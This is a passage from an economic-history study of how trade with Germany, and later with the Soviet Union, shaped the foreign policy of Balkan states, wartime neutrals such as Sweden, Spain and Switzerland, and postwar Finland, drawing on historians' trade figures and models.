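He also argued that southeastern Europe depended on Germany partly because its own trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed. Suppose that before 1914 a country sold 30 per cent of its exports to Germany and 20 per cent to Russia. If the Russian market disappears and nothing else changes, Germany's share rises to 37.5 per cent, although Germany buys no more than before. Once Ritschl had adjusted his figures, the regional pattern of trade looked much like that of 1913. *Endogeneity of Currency Areas and Trade Blocs*, a working paper on the currency blocs of the 1930s, similarly finds that members of those blocs were already trading unusually heavily with one another in the 1920s.

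Regional trade patterns can hide large changes in a single country, and clearing probably did matter in Bulgaria. Germany supplied about 20 per cent of Bulgaria's imports in the early 1920s but two thirds in 1936, and Asenova finds no strong concentration of Bulgaria's trade before clearing began in 1932.

Ritschl's result is also compatible with the influence effect. Even if the dependence came from geography and the loss of the Russian market rather than from Nazi policy, Germany could still use it.

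Ritschl concluded that exploitation generally began with military occupation and was then massive. According to his 1991 article, Germany owed all its clearing partners together 433 million marks at the end of 1935, 244 million at the end of 1937 and 335 million at the end of 1939. The debt then rose to 3,251 million in 1941 and about 20,000 million in 1944. Before the war, clearing was a minor source of credit for Germany as a whole. In 1938 Germany borrowed roughly 100 million marks through clearing, but it covered a far larger gap in its payments with about 1,000 million marks' worth of gold and foreign currency seized in Austria.

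### German trade fairs and business associations

Local merchants and officials also had to want the trade, and German businessmen had been trying to win them over since before Hitler came to power. *Imperial Institutions* (Gross 2010) describes how trade fairs, business associations and institutes for the study of southeastern Europe built a network of agents in the region. The agents trained local merchants, lobbied governments, advertised German products and passed commercial information in both directions. This work mattered most to Saxony, which relied more heavily on exports than any other German region and hosted one of the main fairs, in Leipzig. Tilo von Wilmowsky, who led an association promoting a German-led economic bloc, told a meeting of businessmen in November 1938 that the "psychological atmosphere" was as decisive as practical economic work.

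In *Export Empire*, Gross (2016) adds educational exchanges and development projects to the list. He calls all this soft power, meaning influence through attraction instead of force. In his account, it helped make Germany the Balkan states' largest trading partner and gave Hitler access to resources he needed to rearm. The term does not fit the treatment of Jewish merchants, whom the same networks helped drive out of the trade.

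It is hard to say how much of the trade these efforts produced. The fairs and associations were already active in the 1920s, when Germany's share of Bulgarian trade was much smaller, so the depression and the clearing agreements probably did more to increase it. But the contacts would have helped German firms move quickly once other customers withdrew. They also gave local people with German partners and training a vested interest in the trade.

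### Bulgaria's good years and its unpaid claims

Bulgaria's exports to Germany rose from 1,976 million leva in 1936 to 3,284 million in 1938, and its economy grew considerably during the 1930s. Prices rose by only about 2 per cent a year in the first three years of the recovery, although inflation reached 12.6 per cent in 1937. Berov doubted that peasants and workers were better off in real terms, since expensive German goods used up their gains. The government was lukewarm about clearing, and told a League of Nations survey in the mid-1930s that the agreements had averted "a still greater evil". *Small State Autonomy in Hierarchical Regimes* (Asenova 2013) quotes this reply and argues that Bulgaria was more than a victim, and that small states knowingly gave up some authority over economic policy for short-term gains.

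Germany did not fully keep its side of the bargain with Bulgaria. From 1933 it was supposed to credit 30 per cent of the value of Bulgaria's exports to a special account, which Bulgaria could use to buy goods such as copper, cotton and rubber that Germany itself had to buy abroad with convertible currency. Germany credited about a third of what it owed in 1936, half in 1937 and less than a third in 1938. It made up the difference partly with deliveries from its war ministry and partly with foreign currency, which arrived only in 1938.

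After war broke out, the German army took materials that German firms had meant to send to Bulgaria. By February 1940, according to a report to the German foreign ministry that Asenova found in the archives, Germany owed Bulgaria more than 60 million marks through the clearing account, or about 10 marks for every Bulgarian. Officials in Sofia were finding it harder to defend the trade to businessmen whose orders had not arrived.

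Bulgaria responded by asking for more German goods, including war equipment, railway stock, telephones, farm machinery and trams for Sofia. It warned that it could not go on exporting without them. But later in 1940 it signed another clearing agreement, which ended private barter deals and set up a joint authority to control the trade. If Bulgaria had stopped trading with Germany, it would have been left with marks it could not spend anywhere else.

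The debt then grew far beyond its level in the 1930s. Bulgaria's claims on Germany eventually reached about 900 million marks, which the peace settlement of 1947 annulled. Asenova takes the figure from a talk by the historian Markus Wien. If it is right, more than nine tenths of the claims built up after February 1940, mostly once Bulgaria had joined the Axis and German troops had entered the country. This fits Ritschl's timing, although the troops came as allies rather than conquerors. It also means that the final loss is poor evidence about the trade of the 1930s, when Bulgaria lent Germany fairly small sums and got a market in return.

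Those better years matter more to the question of balancing than the exploitation that followed, because they gave Bulgaria something to lose. By 1939 its exporters, central bank and economic recovery all depended on German purchases, which no other country was offering to replace. The German report of February 1940 warned that if German deliveries did not improve, Bulgarian farmers might start selling to other countries and the other Balkan states would become more cautious about trading with Germany. It recommended that Germany honour its contracts and prioritise deliveries to Bulgaria.

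## Why Balkan states joined or resisted the Axis, 1938–1941

In September 1940 Germany, Italy and Japan signed the Tripartite Pact, a military alliance that Hitler then pressed other European states to join. Six states in the region traded heavily with Germany, but they did not all side with it. Hungary and Romania joined the pact before Bulgaria, which joined in March 1941. Bulgaria sold most of its exports to Germany and may have sided with it for that reason. Yugoslavia joined and had a coup two days later, while Greece and Turkey sided with Britain.

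### Six trading partners compared

The export shares in the table are German figures for 1938 that Asenova reproduces. They seem to count Austria and Czechoslovakia as part of Germany, which would explain why Bulgaria's share is higher than Hirschman's 59 per cent. They leave out Turkey. The 40 per cent for Turkey is a rough estimate: Germany's recorded purchases there, 116 million marks, divided by the total for Turkish exports in Wiener Institut für Wirtschafts- und Konjunkturforschung's *Die Entwicklungstendenzen des Außenhandels in Südosteuropa* (1940). It covers only Germany within its old borders.

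| State | German share of exports, 1938 | Territorial claims or losses | Main military threat | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 63% | Wanted land from Romania, Greece and Yugoslavia | German army in Romania from late 1940; Soviet Union | Joined the pact on 1 March 1941 |
| Hungary | 50% | Lost about two thirds of its territory in 1920 | Germany, on its border from March 1938 | Joined on 20 November 1940 |
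| Yugoslavia | 50% | Held land that Italy, Hungary and Bulgaria wanted | Italy, then Germany | Joined on 25 March 1941; coup on 27 March; Germany invaded on 6 April |
| Greece | 43% | Held land that Bulgaria wanted; wanted islands from Italy | Italy, in Albania from April 1939 | Accepted a British guarantee in 1939; fought Italy from October 1940 |
| Turkey | about 40% | Gained Hatay from French-ruled Syria in 1939 | Italy; Soviet Union | Allied with Britain and France on 19 October 1939, but did not fight |
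| Romania | 36% | Lost about a third of its territory in 1940 | Soviet Union | Joined on 23 November 1940 |

Some of this dependence came from German expansion. In 1938 Yugoslavia bought 33 per cent of its imports from Germany within its old borders and nearly 18 per cent from Austria and Czechoslovakia, according to an official German table, *Der Handelsverkehr wichtiger Länder mit dem Deutschen Reich*. By taking over Austria and the Czech lands, Germany became the source of about half of Yugoslavia's imports without selling it anything more. The same conquests brought the German army to Yugoslavia's border and destroyed Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia's ally. Any added caution in Yugoslavia's policy after 1938 could therefore have come from its trade dependence or from its weaker military position.

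Gross treats the annexation of Austria as a turning point in both trade and diplomacy. He says it convinced many British and French leaders, including British prime minister Neville Chamberlain, that southeastern Europe would naturally fall within Germany's sphere of influence. A Balkan government that wanted to oppose Germany therefore had reason to doubt that anyone would help.

### Hungary and Bulgaria: recovering lost land

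Every Hungarian government between the wars wanted to recover the land Hungary had lost in 1920. On 2 November 1938 the German and Italian foreign ministers, acting as arbitrators in Vienna, gave Hungary a strip of southern Czechoslovakia with about a million people. Hungary seized more Czechoslovak land in March 1939. In the second Vienna Award, on 30 August 1940, Germany and Italy transferred northern Transylvania from Romania to Hungary, which joined the Tripartite Pact less than three months later.

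Hungary did not always do what Germany wanted, although Germany was by far its largest customer. In September 1939, the prime minister, Pál Teleki, refused to let Germany use a Hungarian railway for its attack on Poland, and he let Polish refugees into the country. In April 1941, however, Hungary joined the German invasion of Yugoslavia, four months after signing a treaty of friendship with it, and Teleki killed himself over the decision.

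Hungary was about as dependent on German trade in 1941 as it had been in 1939, so trade cannot easily explain the change in its policy. By then, France had fallen and Germany was offering Hungary a share of Yugoslavia. Hungary also needed German goodwill to keep northern Transylvania, which Romania wanted back. The Vienna Awards gave Germany influence similar to Hirschman's influence effect, except that Hungary feared losing land rather than a market.

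Schweller's argument that states often side with a stronger power for gain fits Hungary well. He calls states with limited territorial ambitions "jackals" when they follow a more powerful aggressor to share its gains. Hungary had little reason to defend the borders of 1920, and Germany was the only great power willing and able to change them in Hungary's favour.

Bulgaria fits the trade-dependence explanation less neatly. Romania returned southern Dobruja to it on 7 September 1940 under German pressure, although Britain and the Soviet Union had also supported the claim. Bulgaria did not have to join the Tripartite Pact in return. That autumn Tsar Boris III declined an Italian invitation to attack Greece, put off Hitler's request to join the pact and turned down a Soviet offer of a mutual assistance treaty.

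Bulgaria joined the Axis under pressure on 1 March 1941. German troops were waiting across the Danube in Romania for a route into Greece, which gave Bulgaria reason to fear refusing. Germany also promised it an outlet to the Aegean Sea, and after Greece and Yugoslavia had fallen, Bulgarian troops occupied much of Thrace and Macedonia. Trade alone does not explain Bulgaria's timing, because it had traded heavily with Germany for years and was more dependent than Hungary and Romania, yet it held out longer than they did.

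### Romania: from a trade treaty to the Axis

Romania wanted to keep the large territories it had gained after the First World War. It was allied with France and, through the Little Entente, with Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia against Hungarian claims. According to Asenova, its foreign minister Nicolae Titulescu successfully balanced relations with Russia, France and Germany until 1936.

Romania was also less dependent on Germany because it had oil, which it could sell anywhere for convertible currency. British and Anglo-Dutch investors owned more than a third of the capital in its refineries, while German investors owned less than 1 per cent. Asenova notes that Germany regarded the Little Entente, to which Romania belonged, as hostile and was unwilling to make economic concessions to Romania. The two countries did not sign their clearing and trade agreements until March 1935. So in the early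 1930s Romania's alliances limited its trade with Germany, the reverse of what the claim that trade dependence keeps weaker states from opposing a stronger one would suggest.

On 23 March 1939, eight days after German troops entered Prague, Romania signed a new trade treaty with Germany. Germany secured a quarter of Romania's oil production and free zones in Romania's Danube and Black Sea ports. Romania was to grow more of the crops Germany wanted, instead of relying on grain, and to direct its industry towards timber and oil processing. In the same year, Romania devalued its currency against the mark, which made its goods cheaper for Germany but not for France or Britain.

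The treaty gave Germany a say in what Romania produced, but Romania had not yet chosen a side. On 13 April it accepted a British and French guarantee of its independence. Romania hedged in this way for more than a year.

Asenova attributes Romania's turn away from France mainly to economic nationalism, since its leaders wanted to industrialise and Germany could help. But she cites a French account that attributes the concessions of 1939 to fear of the Soviet Union. Romania was trying to show that it belonged to Germany's sphere, unaware that Germany would make a pact with the Soviet Union that August. In the pact's secret protocol, Germany declared no political interest in Bessarabia, a province Romania had taken from Russia in 1918.

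France signed an armistice with Germany on 22 June 1940. Four days later the Soviet Union demanded Bessarabia and northern Bukovina, and Romania gave them up. On 1 July Romania renounced the British guarantee. King Carol II then looked to Germany for protection, but Hitler wanted him to settle with Hungary and Bulgaria first, so Romania ceded northern Transylvania to Hungary and southern Dobruja to Bulgaria. German troops arrived in October, and Romania joined the Tripartite Pact on 23 November.

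Romania joined the Axis 20 months after its trade treaty with Germany but only five months after the Soviet ultimatum. The treaty may have made this easier, but France's defeat and fear of the Soviet Union seem to have been decisive. By then, an alliance with Germany also offered Romania its best chance of recovering Bessarabia.

### Yugoslavia, Greece and Turkey: opposing a main customer

When Yugoslavia's ministers signed the pact on 25 March 1941, every neighbour except Greece belonged to the Axis or had Axis troops on its soil. Germany promised not to ask Yugoslavia to provide troops or let the German army pass through. These mild terms suggest that Yugoslavia still had some room to bargain, even though it was nearly surrounded and depended on trade with Germany.

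On 27 March a group of officers overthrew the regent, Prince Paul, while crowds in Belgrade demonstrated against the pact. Hitler ordered an invasion the same day. It began on 6 April, and the Yugoslav army surrendered on 17 April.

The coup shows that heavy trade with Germany did not give everyone in Yugoslavia a reason to submit. Army officers did not depend on pig or copper exports for their income, and some considered the pact a humiliation. But the previous cabinet, which had to weigh the consequences at length, had signed the pact. The new government told Germany that it would respect the pact, and it had no time to develop its policy.

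Greece accepted a security guarantee from Britain and France in April 1939, days after Italy occupied neighbouring Albania. The choice was surprising given Greece's trade with Germany and the background of its dictator, Ioannis Metaxas, who had trained as an officer in Germany and ran an authoritarian state. But Greece also depended on Britain, because much of its grain came by sea and the British navy could stop the ships.

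On 28 October 1940 Metaxas rejected an Italian ultimatum, and the Greek army drove the Italians back into Albania. In January 1941 he declined a British offer of a small force because he feared it would provoke a German invasion but be too small to stop it. Greece therefore limited its balancing against Germany for military rather than economic reasons.

Turkey made the clearest break when it signed a mutual assistance treaty with Britain and France in October 1939. Germany supplied 51 per cent of Turkey's imports that year, according to *Der Handelsverkehr wichtiger Länder mit dem Deutschen Reich*. Britain and France offered loans and credit for arms, and France had agreed that June to hand over Hatay. Turkey therefore also gained land through its choice of partners, but from Germany's opponents.

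A protocol to Turkey's 1939 treaty with Britain and France excused Turkey from any action that might lead to war with the Soviet Union, and Turkey used it to stay out when Italy entered the war in June 1940. A year later, with the German army in Greece and Bulgaria, Turkey signed a treaty of friendship with Germany and soon resumed selling it chromite.

Greece and Turkey tried to trade less with Germany when war broke out. The Wiener Institut, which worked under German rule and argued that the region could not do without German trade, compared the last four months of 1939 with the same months of 1938. Greek exports fell by 19 per cent and Turkish exports by 33 per cent, while Bulgaria's rose by 34 per cent. Turkish imports fell by 55 per cent. Britain and France roughly doubled their share of both countries' exports. The American share of Greek exports rose from 19 to 32 per cent, but this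 fell far short of making up for the loss.

The institute had a political motive for stressing these losses, and the war at sea probably caused some of them. Even so, the losses suggest that both countries depended on German trade and that reducing it was expensive. Greece increased its trade with Germany again in early 1940, but it kept the British guarantee and fought Italy, Germany's ally, that autumn.

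### How well trade, territory and fear fit the outcomes

Trade shares did not decide which states joined the Axis and stayed in it. Bulgaria, Hungary and Yugoslavia sold the largest shares of their exports to Germany, but the three that joined and stayed were Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. Ranking the six states by trade share therefore identifies two of the three correctly, and picking three at random would do at least as well half the time. The match improves if Yugoslavia's two days in the pact count as joining, but Romania remains a serious exception because it had the lowest share of all.

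Territorial claims explain these choices better than trade does. Hungary and Bulgaria had the largest claims against their neighbours, and both sided with Germany, which could satisfy them. Greece and Yugoslavia mostly wanted to keep the land they had, and the islands that Greece wanted belonged to Italy. Romania was in a similar position until the summer of 1940, when it lost land to the Soviet Union that only Germany might help it recover. This explanation fits all six states, although it is easier to explain six cases afterwards than to predict them.

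Fear is also important, but we cannot predict what a government will do from fear alone. Romania, Yugoslavia and Greece were all afraid, but Romania and Yugoslavia joined the pact while Greece accepted help from Britain. The difference may be whether help could arrive. The British navy could reach Greece and Turkey through the Mediterranean, but after the fall of France no friendly power could easily send an army to Hungary, Romania or Bulgaria. This fits what Walt expected of weak states without allies.

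The six states responded very differently to the same customer, and their territorial interests and access to British support explain those differences better than their export shares do. Trade may still have influenced them, and Ross's problem of separating its influence from that of military power remains.

### Whether trade had its effect earlier

A defender of the trade explanation could reply that 1940 is too late to look for the influence of trade. By then German trade might already have weakened these countries' ties to France and discouraged them from buying arms elsewhere, leaving them few choices once war came.

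Yugoslavia provides the best evidence that trade dependence can keep a weaker state from opposing a stronger one. Germany's share of its exports rose from about 9 per cent in the late 1920s to 24 per cent in 1936, according to figures Asenova cites, while trade with France fell to about 2 per cent of the total. Part of the change came about because Yugoslavia joined the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy, an important customer, after Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. Germany replaced much of the lost trade. It also offered diplomatic help against Italy's support for Croatian separatists. In 1937 Yugoslavia signed a friendship treaty with Italy and rejected a French proposal for a mutual assistance pact with the Little Entente.

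The timing fits both the trade explanation and a military one. In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, the demilitarised zone on the French border, which made it much harder for France to help its eastern allies by invading Germany. Romania dismissed Titulescu that August. Germany was then buying only about a fifth of Romania's exports, so fear for its trade could hardly have been Romania's only motive.

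France's own trade policy also weakened its position. Roselli (2014) explains in *Germany’s and Italy’s Relations with Southeastern Europe* that French self-sufficiency and Britain's trade preferences for its empire from 1932 closed two major markets to Balkan exports. Farmers and merchants in Yugoslavia and Romania therefore had little economic reason to defend the connection with France. This political effect came from an ally's failure to buy their exports rather than a rival's threat to stop buying them.

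The same institute's *Die Ostmark im großdeutschen Südosthandel* (1939) describes how most Balkan states still tried to redirect their exports to countries with convertible currency when world prices rose in 1936 and 1937. Germany's share of the six states' exports, excluding sales to Austria, fell from 28.5 to 26.2 per cent in 1937. It rose to 34 per cent in 1938, after prices had fallen and the German market looked attractive again. The states seem to have returned to it because nobody else would buy enough, rather than because they had decided to side with Germany.

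The evidence that trade made Balkan states dependent on German weapons is weaker. A country with unspent marks in Berlin had a good reason to buy German arms, since French or British ones would have used up scarce convertible currency. But Romania began rearming openly in 1934, and Asenova dates its first purchases of German arms to 1940, although some German fighter aircraft had arrived in 1939. Romania and Yugoslavia relied on Czechoslovak arms factories, so Germany's capture of those factories in March 1939 did more than trade to cut both countries off from other suppliers.

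Greece and Turkey bought German weapons before the war but sided with Britain anyway. Germany held back guns that Turkey had ordered in 1939, but Turkey still signed a treaty with Britain that October. Showing that trade deterred rearmament would require evidence that a government turned down weapons from another supplier to protect its sales to Germany.

Trade may have had a more modest effect, helping to keep the six states neutral. Gross argues that after 1938 Germany turned its commercial leverage into political influence over neutral countries. None of the six went to war when Germany attacked Poland in September 1939, and their neutrality and supplies were valuable to Germany. Wagner's reasoning suggests that trade would be most effective in a case like this, since none of them had a strong wish to fight for Poland. But they might have stayed neutral without so much German trade. Norway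 and the Netherlands also stayed neutral that September, and in 1938 they had bought only 18 and 21 per cent of their imports from Germany.

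## Wartime neutrals that sold strategic goods to Germany

In 1941 more than four fifths of Sweden's foreign trade was with the Axis countries and the territory they controlled. By that measure Sweden depended on Germany even more than Bulgaria had in 1938. Yet Sweden stayed out of the Axis, rearmed, and let the British smuggle ball bearings past the German navy. It could do this partly because Germany had no comparable replacement for Sweden's rich iron ore, whereas Germany could have bought tobacco from other growers if Bulgaria had stopped selling.

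Switzerland, Spain, Portugal and Turkey also had something Germany couldn't easily replace. Hirschman's theory allows for such cases, but Germany was the more dependent side only for particular goods. All five countries wanted German coal, machinery or weapons, and a complete halt in trade would probably have hurt most of them sooner than it hurt Germany.

### Swedish ore and bearings for German coal

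Sweden supplied 41 per cent of Germany's iron ore in 1939, measured by iron content, and still over 27 per cent in 1943, when Germany controlled the mines of Lorraine and Luxembourg. Making a ton of pig iron in the Ruhr cost about 46 marks with Swedish ore and 97 with German ore, according to a German steel industry report from the mid-1930s cited in *The Economics of Neutrality* (Golson, 2011).

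German aircraft and tank makers also needed ball bearings. In 1942, the Swedish company SKF and its German subsidiary supplied 59 per cent of Germany's bearings. Sweden had less bargaining power than this share suggests, because most of these bearings came from the subsidiary's factories in Schweinfurt, which Germany could have taken over. The bearings shipped from Sweden were worth 33 million kronor, out of a total German supply worth 478 million.

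In return Sweden received coal and coke. From mid-1940 to 1943 Germany provided about 23 per cent of all Sweden's energy, and the only substitute, Swedish timber, cost about three times as much.

Sweden's main concession on iron ore was the price, which it held down until 1945 while other prices climbed. Golson cites an estimate that Sweden could have raised its ore exports to German-controlled Europe by 73 per cent, partly by redirecting ore the Allies had previously bought, but the tonnage never exceeded the 1938 level. Wagner's argument would predict such a discount, but Sweden also made political concessions. From July 1940 it let German soldiers travel on its railways to and from Norway, which was a more serious concession than keeping quiet about a dispute.

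Sweden also raised its defence spending from $322 million in 1939 to $527 million in 1942, in 1938 dollars. Its trade dependence did not prevent internal balancing, or building up its own military strength, although Sweden sought no alliance against Germany.

### Golson's prices and trade balances

Golson wanted to know whether Germany exploited Sweden, Switzerland and Spain through trade. He sorted their trade statistics into the same categories and added smuggled goods he had traced in the archives. For each category he divided value by tonnage to get a price per ton, then combined these prices into one index for exports and one for imports. Dividing the export index by the import index gives the terms of trade. A figure of 85 means a given quantity of exports bought 15 per cent fewer imports than in the base year.

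He also compared the total value of goods going each way. A country with an import surplus usually has to borrow or pay the difference. But in wartime goods were scarcer than money, and a neutral that received more goods than it sent was not giving Germany free supplies.

| Trade with Germany | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's terms of trade (1938 = 100) | 85 | 88 | 96 or 114 | 97 | 104 |
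| Sweden's import surplus, million kronor | 200 | 172 | 233 | 398 | 522 |
| Spain's terms of trade (1939 = 100) | 119 | 108 | 160 | 356 | 342 |
| Spain's import surplus, million pesetas | 0 | −167 | −65 | −2 | 271 |

From 1939 to 1944, Sweden's import surplus with Germany and German-controlled countries was 1.8 billion kronor, about 15 per cent of its 1938 national income.

Both countries' terms of trade improved as Germany's position in the war weakened, but the Swedish improvement is uncertain. Golson gives two export price indices for 1942, which is why the table has two figures. Prices per ton can also rise because a country ships more valuable goods within a category. Golson notes that Sweden was exporting more costly manufactures and importing more cheap, heavy goods such as coal. Both changes make its terms look better than they were. The price of a single product is easier to interpret.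 Germany paid 6 per cent less for Swedish ball bearings in 1941 than in 1938, but by 1944 it paid nearly twice the 1938 price.

Spain sold Germany only 6 million pesetas' worth of goods in the base year, 1939, mostly cork, so the level of the index for its terms of trade with Germany means little. The rise between 1941 and 1943 is too large to dismiss. However, Spain's terms with the United States also improved by a factor of two and a half in those years, even though the United States was winning the war. Competition for Spanish minerals explains both increases better than Germany's decline does.

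### Swiss credit and Alpine railways

Switzerland sold Germany machinery, metal goods and precision instruments, and it needed German coal. It also controlled Alpine railway tunnels that Germany used to send coal to Italy after the British navy stopped deliveries by sea. The Swiss army prepared to blow up the tunnels, so a German invasion might have closed the route.

Golson (2014), in *Swiss Trade with the Allies and the Axis Powers*, found that Germany sent Switzerland more goods than it received and paid higher prices for Swiss goods. These terms were less generous than they appear, because Germany also owed Switzerland other payments. In 1939, Switzerland bought £10.2 million more in goods from Germany than it sold there, but it received a net £9.4 million from Germany for services and in private transfers.

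Switzerland's larger concession was credit. In a column for the economics website VoxEU, Golson puts Germany's unpaid balance in 1945 at nearly 10.7 per cent of Swiss GDP. The Swiss central bank also bought German gold, much of it looted, and paid in francs. Germany needed francs to buy goods in other neutral countries, since few sellers wanted marks. Swiss dealers paid 0.56 francs for a mark in banknotes at the end of 1940 and 0.07 at the end of 1944, while the official rate stayed at about 1.73 throughout the war.

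Neutral states left some of their promises to Germany mostly unfulfilled. According to the VoxEU column, Switzerland promised thousands of workers but let only 1,800 go, and Spain promised 100,000 but never had as many as 10,000 there.

### Bidding for wolfram and chromite

Wolfram is the ore of tungsten, which German industry used in cutting tools and armour-piercing shells. Germany lost its overland supplies from Asia when it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Spain and Portugal became its main sources.

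In March 1942 Spain opened its wolfram market to competing foreign buyers. Britain and the United States were buying wolfram pre-emptively, to keep it from Germany. Their joint budget for the first six months, which also covered wool and sheepskins, was £14 million. Spain taxed the trade heavily. In April 1943 a ton cost about $22,300, plus $9,100 in tax.

These profits depended on having two bidders. In August 1943 Germany ran out of pesetas and prepared to leave the market, and the price of wolfram fell from 243 to 130 pesetas a kilo within the month. Three months later the Spanish government offered Germany 420 million pesetas towards the debts Spain owed it from the Spanish Civil War and allowed it to spend the money on wolfram, which brought Germany back as a buyer.

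Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, wanted modern weapons. Germany had earlier balked at a Spanish order that included 40 bombers and 200 tanks. Arms rose from less than 1 per cent of Spain's imports from Germany in 1941 to 62 per cent in 1943. By then Germany was giving up equipment its own army needed, which is better evidence of Spain's bargaining power than the price index.

Portugal also sold wolfram to both sides. Germany paid partly in steel and coal. Britain, Portugal's old ally, bought largely on credit, and by the end of the war its debt to Portugal equalled 28.6 per cent of Portuguese GDP, according to the VoxEU column.

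Turkey had chromite, the ore of chromium, which steelmakers need for hard alloys. In January 1940, a few months after its treaty with Britain and France, it agreed to sell them its chromite on the condition that they also buy dried fruit. In October 1941 it promised Germany chromite from 1943 in exchange for weapons. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, warned Hitler in November 1943 that without supplies from Turkey and the Balkans, Germany's chromium would last only about half a year.

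### Allied permits, payments and oil

The Allies could also threaten to stop trade, because the neutrals needed goods from overseas. Britain issued certificates called navicerts for cargoes it would let through its blockade. In December 1939 Sweden promised to keep its exports to Germany at or below their 1938 value, and Britain promised to speed up the certificates. Sweden's promise broke down after Germany conquered Norway, when Swedish ships came to need German as well as British consent to reach the Atlantic. In 1941 Sweden's exports to German-controlled Europe were worth more than three times their 1938 value.

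The Allies still had leverage over Sweden through oil. By 1944 they supplied 93 per cent of its mineral oil, including fuel for its armed forces, and they informally linked these deliveries to the supply of Swedish ball bearings. British ships ran the German blockade to collect the bearings, and British, American and Swedish aircraft made 727 round trips between Sweden and Britain in 1944. The Swedish manufacturer SKF provided about 31 per cent of Britain's supply through exports and a factory in Luton. The bearings trade with Britain was small compared with Sweden's trade with Germany, but Britain badly needed the bearings for aircraft.

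In September 1943 Sweden agreed with the Allies to cut its exports of ore and bearings to Germany, and Germany accepted the cuts the following January. When Sweden refused to stop exporting bearings completely, the Allies offered the bearing manufacturer SKF 22 million kronor in cash, compensation for the American bombing of its Schweinfurt factories, and the release of its frozen assets in the United States. Under the resulting deal, SKF withheld goods worth about three quarters of the previous year's deliveries from April to October 1944. But it sent Germany more bearing steel and machinery instead, and German weapons production continued to grow.

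Spain rejected an Allied request to ban wolfram exports in late 1943. The United States stopped oil shipments to Spain in January 1944, and Britain stopped coal shipments in February. In May Spain partly gave way, agreeing to limit Germany to 600 tons of wolfram a year, withdraw its soldiers from the Russian front and restrain the German consulate in Tangier. The Allies also had reason to compromise, because by April they had no pesetas left for their own purchases. The wolfram limit was not really enforced until later that summer, when Spain confiscated Germany's remaining stocks and Germany lost control of the French side of the border.

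Turkey stopped selling chromite to Germany in April 1944 and Portugal banned wolfram exports in June, both under Allied pressure. Germany fought on for about a year, much longer than Speer's warning implied. Neutrals could charge high prices for goods that buyers feared losing, even if the buyers could have managed without them for a time.

### When invasion looked better than trade

Golson explains the neutrals' survival with a simple model. X is what Germany would gain by invading a neutral, after subtracting the cost. Z is the value of the concessions the neutral offers, and Y is what the neutral would lose in a war. Trade continues as long as

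X < Z < Y.

If Germany would invade unless it received concessions worth more than 50, and the neutral would concede up to 200 to avoid invasion, any concession between those figures keeps the peace. A stronger army helps the neutral by lowering Germany's minimum. Trade with Germany's enemy raises that minimum, because Germany also counts the benefit its enemy receives. If that benefit is 30, the neutral must offer Germany more than 80. Sweden therefore had a good reason to keep its exports to Britain quiet.

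Norway exported useful goods, including fish and metals, and its port of Narvik shipped Swedish ore to Germany in winter, but Germany still invaded in April 1940. Norway had about 56,000 men under arms and no tanks, while Sweden could field some 400,000 men. Germany also feared that Britain would land in Norway first, and British ships had laid mines in Norwegian waters the day before the invasion. Selling Germany more goods would not have removed that fear, because Norway was too weak to keep the British out. Belgium and the Netherlands had a similar problem, since Germany wanted their territory for its attack on France.

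Conquest could also be profitable. *Paying for Hitler's War* reports that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany under occupation, although Denmark delivered only about a tenth. According to GloCoBank, France ended the war with more than 8 billion marks in unpaid clearing claims, and Belgium with more than 5 billion. Sweden, which Germany never occupied, had recovered most of what Germany owed it. A neutral therefore couldn't assume that Germany would find trade cheaper than invasion.

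The model's weakness is that Golson can judge whether a neutral's concessions were large enough only by whether Germany invaded. He also infers motives from trade figures without examining the governments' deliberations. German military records would be a better test, since Germany may have spared some neutrals only because most of its army was in Russia after June 1941.

The model implies that a neutral will concede less as invasion becomes less likely. Sweden did this in August 1943, when it stopped the regular transit of German soldiers, even though about three quarters of its trade that year was still with the Axis and its factories still ran largely on German coal.

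## Finland's trade with the Soviet Union and its foreign policy

For more than four decades after 1944, Finland bordered the Soviet Union, a far stronger power that could have invaded it and that also bought a large part of its exports. The danger of invasion did not ease for Finland as it had for Sweden in 1943.

"Finlandization" means that a small country defers to a powerful neighbour in foreign policy, and to some extent at home, while keeping its independence and its own political system. The word came from West German debates in the late 1960s about relations with the Soviet Union, and it was usually an insult. In *"Finlandization" in Action*, the American intelligence analyst Carolyn Ekedahl (1972) examined Finland to see what Finlandization might look like in western Europe. She found that Finns limited their own independence in order to protect it. Newspapers, for example, avoided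 criticising the Soviet Union although no law censored them.

### Defeat, reparations and the 1948 treaty

Finland fought the Soviet Union from 1939 to 1940 and again, alongside Germany, from 1941 to 1944. It lost both wars and about a tenth of its territory, but the Soviet army never occupied the country. Finland had to pay the Soviet Union $300 million in reparations, largely in ships and machinery, and finished delivering them in 1952. To make these goods, it had to expand shipyards and engineering works that could not compete in the West. These industries still needed the Soviet Union as a customer after Finland had paid the debt.

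In February 1948 Stalin wrote to President J. K. Paasikivi proposing a pact like those the Soviet Union had just made with Romania and Hungary, as jkpaasikivi.fi's *YYA and the fear of a coup in spring 1948* recounts. The treaty Finland signed in April was milder. Finland promised to resist, with Soviet help if necessary, any attack by Germany or its allies on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. The two governments would consult if there was a threat of such an attack, and neither would join an alliance against the other.

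Finland gave up seeking allies against the Soviet Union in 1948. At the time, the Soviet Union took only about an eighth of Finland's exports, and the two countries' first five-year trade agreement was still years away, so dependence on the later trade cannot explain the decision.

### Oil for ships and machinery

From 1952 to 1990, Finland and the Soviet Union traded under five-year agreements and settled payments through a clearing account (Matala 2022, *Negotiating bilateralism*). Finland mainly bought oil and other raw materials, and sold ships, machinery, paper and clothing. Under one five-year pact, which *Time* valued at $1.5 billion, Finland exchanged icebreakers and papermaking machinery for wheat, coal, oil and cars.

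Because its trade with the Soviet Union was supposed to balance, Finland could sell more only if it also bought more. In 1958 its government asked Western oil companies to supply less so that it could import more Soviet oil (Jensen-Eriksen 2014, *Market, Competitor or Battlefield?*). Finland deliberately went against Hirschman's rule that small states should avoid trading too much with any one large state, because it wanted to keep its shipyards and factories busy.

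The table gives Jensen-Eriksen's figures for three customers' average shares of Finnish exports, in per cent.

| Years | Soviet Union | Britain | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 12.7 | 26.7 | 2.7 |
| 1951–55 | 17.5 | 24.9 | 8.0 |
| 1956–60 | 17.1 | 22.8 | 10.4 |
| 1961–65 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
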